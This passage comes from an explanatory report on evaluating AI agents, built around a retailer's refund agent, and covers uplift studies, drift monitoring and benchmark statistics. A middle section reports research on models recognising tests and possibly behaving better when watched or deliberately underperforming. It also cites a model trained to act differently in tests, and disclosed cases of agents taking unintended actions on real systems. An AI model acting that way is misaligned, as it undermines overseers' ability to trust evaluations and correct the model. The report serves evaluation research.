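METR has since tried a design that doesn't ask anyone to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all tried to make the same model-training program run faster, and were randomly assigned to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Participants couldn't withhold the task, but one task can't represent a developer's whole job, and the study compares Fable 5 with an older model rather than with no AI.

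Faster coding may not lead to faster delivery. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* summarises a Harvard study of more than 700 software companies up to March 2026. After companies introduced coding agents, they produced 30% more lines of code, but releases didn't rise significantly, and the time from submitting a change to merging it grew by 49%. The companies weren't a randomised sample, so other factors may explain part of these changes. The results fit METR's finding that maintainers would reject much of the AI-written code that passes its tests. The retailer should measure how long customers wait for a final answer as well as how fast the agent decides, because cases it escalates may have to wait for a supervisor.

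### Watching for drift after release

A good trial result can go out of date when the policy, the customers or the model changes. Tabassi and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring agents for as long as they are in use. The retailer can do this by reviewing a random sample of decisions each week.

Suppose staff review 50 decisions a week and normally find errors in 5% of them. If the retailer investigates whenever they find seven or more errors in a week, it will have a false alarm about once every 85 weeks. If a new policy on damage claims raises the error rate to 15%, the retailer has a 64% chance of noticing in the first week and a 95% chance within three weeks. A rise to 8% would take about ten weeks to notice on average. With a monthly sample of the same size, these delays would be roughly four times as long.

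Random samples can easily miss rare, serious errors, so the retailer should also look at every complaint and every unusually large refund, but keep those cases out of the error rate.

Repeating a fixed test helps to find the cause of a decline. If the agent's live results get worse while its test score holds steady, the requests or the policy have probably changed. If both get worse, it is more likely that the agent itself has changed, perhaps because the supplier updated the model.

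### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Test results can also differ from live ones because the model recognises the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models the records of 413 test conversations and 333 real ones and asked which were which. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 (0.5 is chance), and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Among the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, the newest in each family did best.

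A model that recognises a test could behave better than usual because it expects to be watched. It could also behave worse because it decides that nothing in a simulation has consequences, or deliberately underperform, so test results could be biased in either direction. A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted and act on it, and Li and colleagues didn't measure whether models do.

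Other work suggests that models can distinguish tests from real use without being asked to. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers could separate test prompts from real-use prompts using the internal activity of all six models they studied. The evidence on whether this affects behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. The same paper describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to act differently in tests, then changed its internal activity so that it acted during a test as it did with real users. It also cites a 2026 Anthropic document which says an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise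 the evaluation.

Recognising a test matters most when the test measures honesty or rule-following, because the model can choose to behave well. It matters less for a hard coding task, where recognising the test doesn't give the model the answer, though it may still look for shortcuts. Silent running helps because the requests are real, although an agent might realise it is being tested if its payments never go through. The retailer can also mix invented requests into the silent run and check whether the agent follows the policy more strictly on those than on similar live ones.

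Tests can also leave out situations that nobody thought of. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed cases in which their agents had taken unintended actions, some of which affected real systems outside the companies. Some of Anthropic's cases happened during evaluations. Both companies test their models extensively, so the disclosures are good evidence that even large test programmes miss situations that agents later encounter. It is hard to estimate from the disclosures how often this happens, because we would also need to know how many runs there were and how many incidents went unnoticed.

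### When a benchmark is the better instrument

Field trials are slow and expensive, and the models they test may be obsolete before the results appear. In one trial, METR tested tools from February to June 2025, and by February 2026 it no longer considered the result a good guide to current tools. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents' success on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. A trial that started in March and reported in October would have described agents with half the October success rate. Tabassi and colleagues add that the cost of field testing limits who can do it.

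This is a strong objection to using field trials to rank models, but a weaker one when the finding is about people. Customers will keep leaving out facts whichever model the retailer uses, so a trial that reveals this gives the retailer something to test in every later model.

Benchmarks also need fewer requests to detect a small difference between two agents. Suppose one agent is right on 90% of requests and another on 92%. A randomised trial needs about 3,200 requests for each agent, or 6,400 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In a benchmark, both agents can attempt the same requests. If the better agent alone is right on 4% of them and the other alone is right on 2%, about 1,200 requests are enough. The retailer can repeat that test overnight whenever a supplier changes a model.

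Testing has the greatest advantage over real use when conditions are rare or dangerous. If a payment goes through without a confirmation once in every 1,000 requests, a retailer with 10,000 requests a month would need three months to see 30 cases, and some customers might get two refunds in that time. A test can produce 30 such cases in an afternoon. Testing has the same advantage for studying fraud attempts and for comparing ten candidate models, only one of which the retailer will use.

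A benchmark is a good substitute for a trial only if its scores predict live results. To check this, the retailer can record the test score of each version of the agent it releases, along with the version's error rate on a random sample of live cases. If versions that score higher on the test don't make fewer errors with customers, the retailer should rebuild the test before using it to choose the next version.
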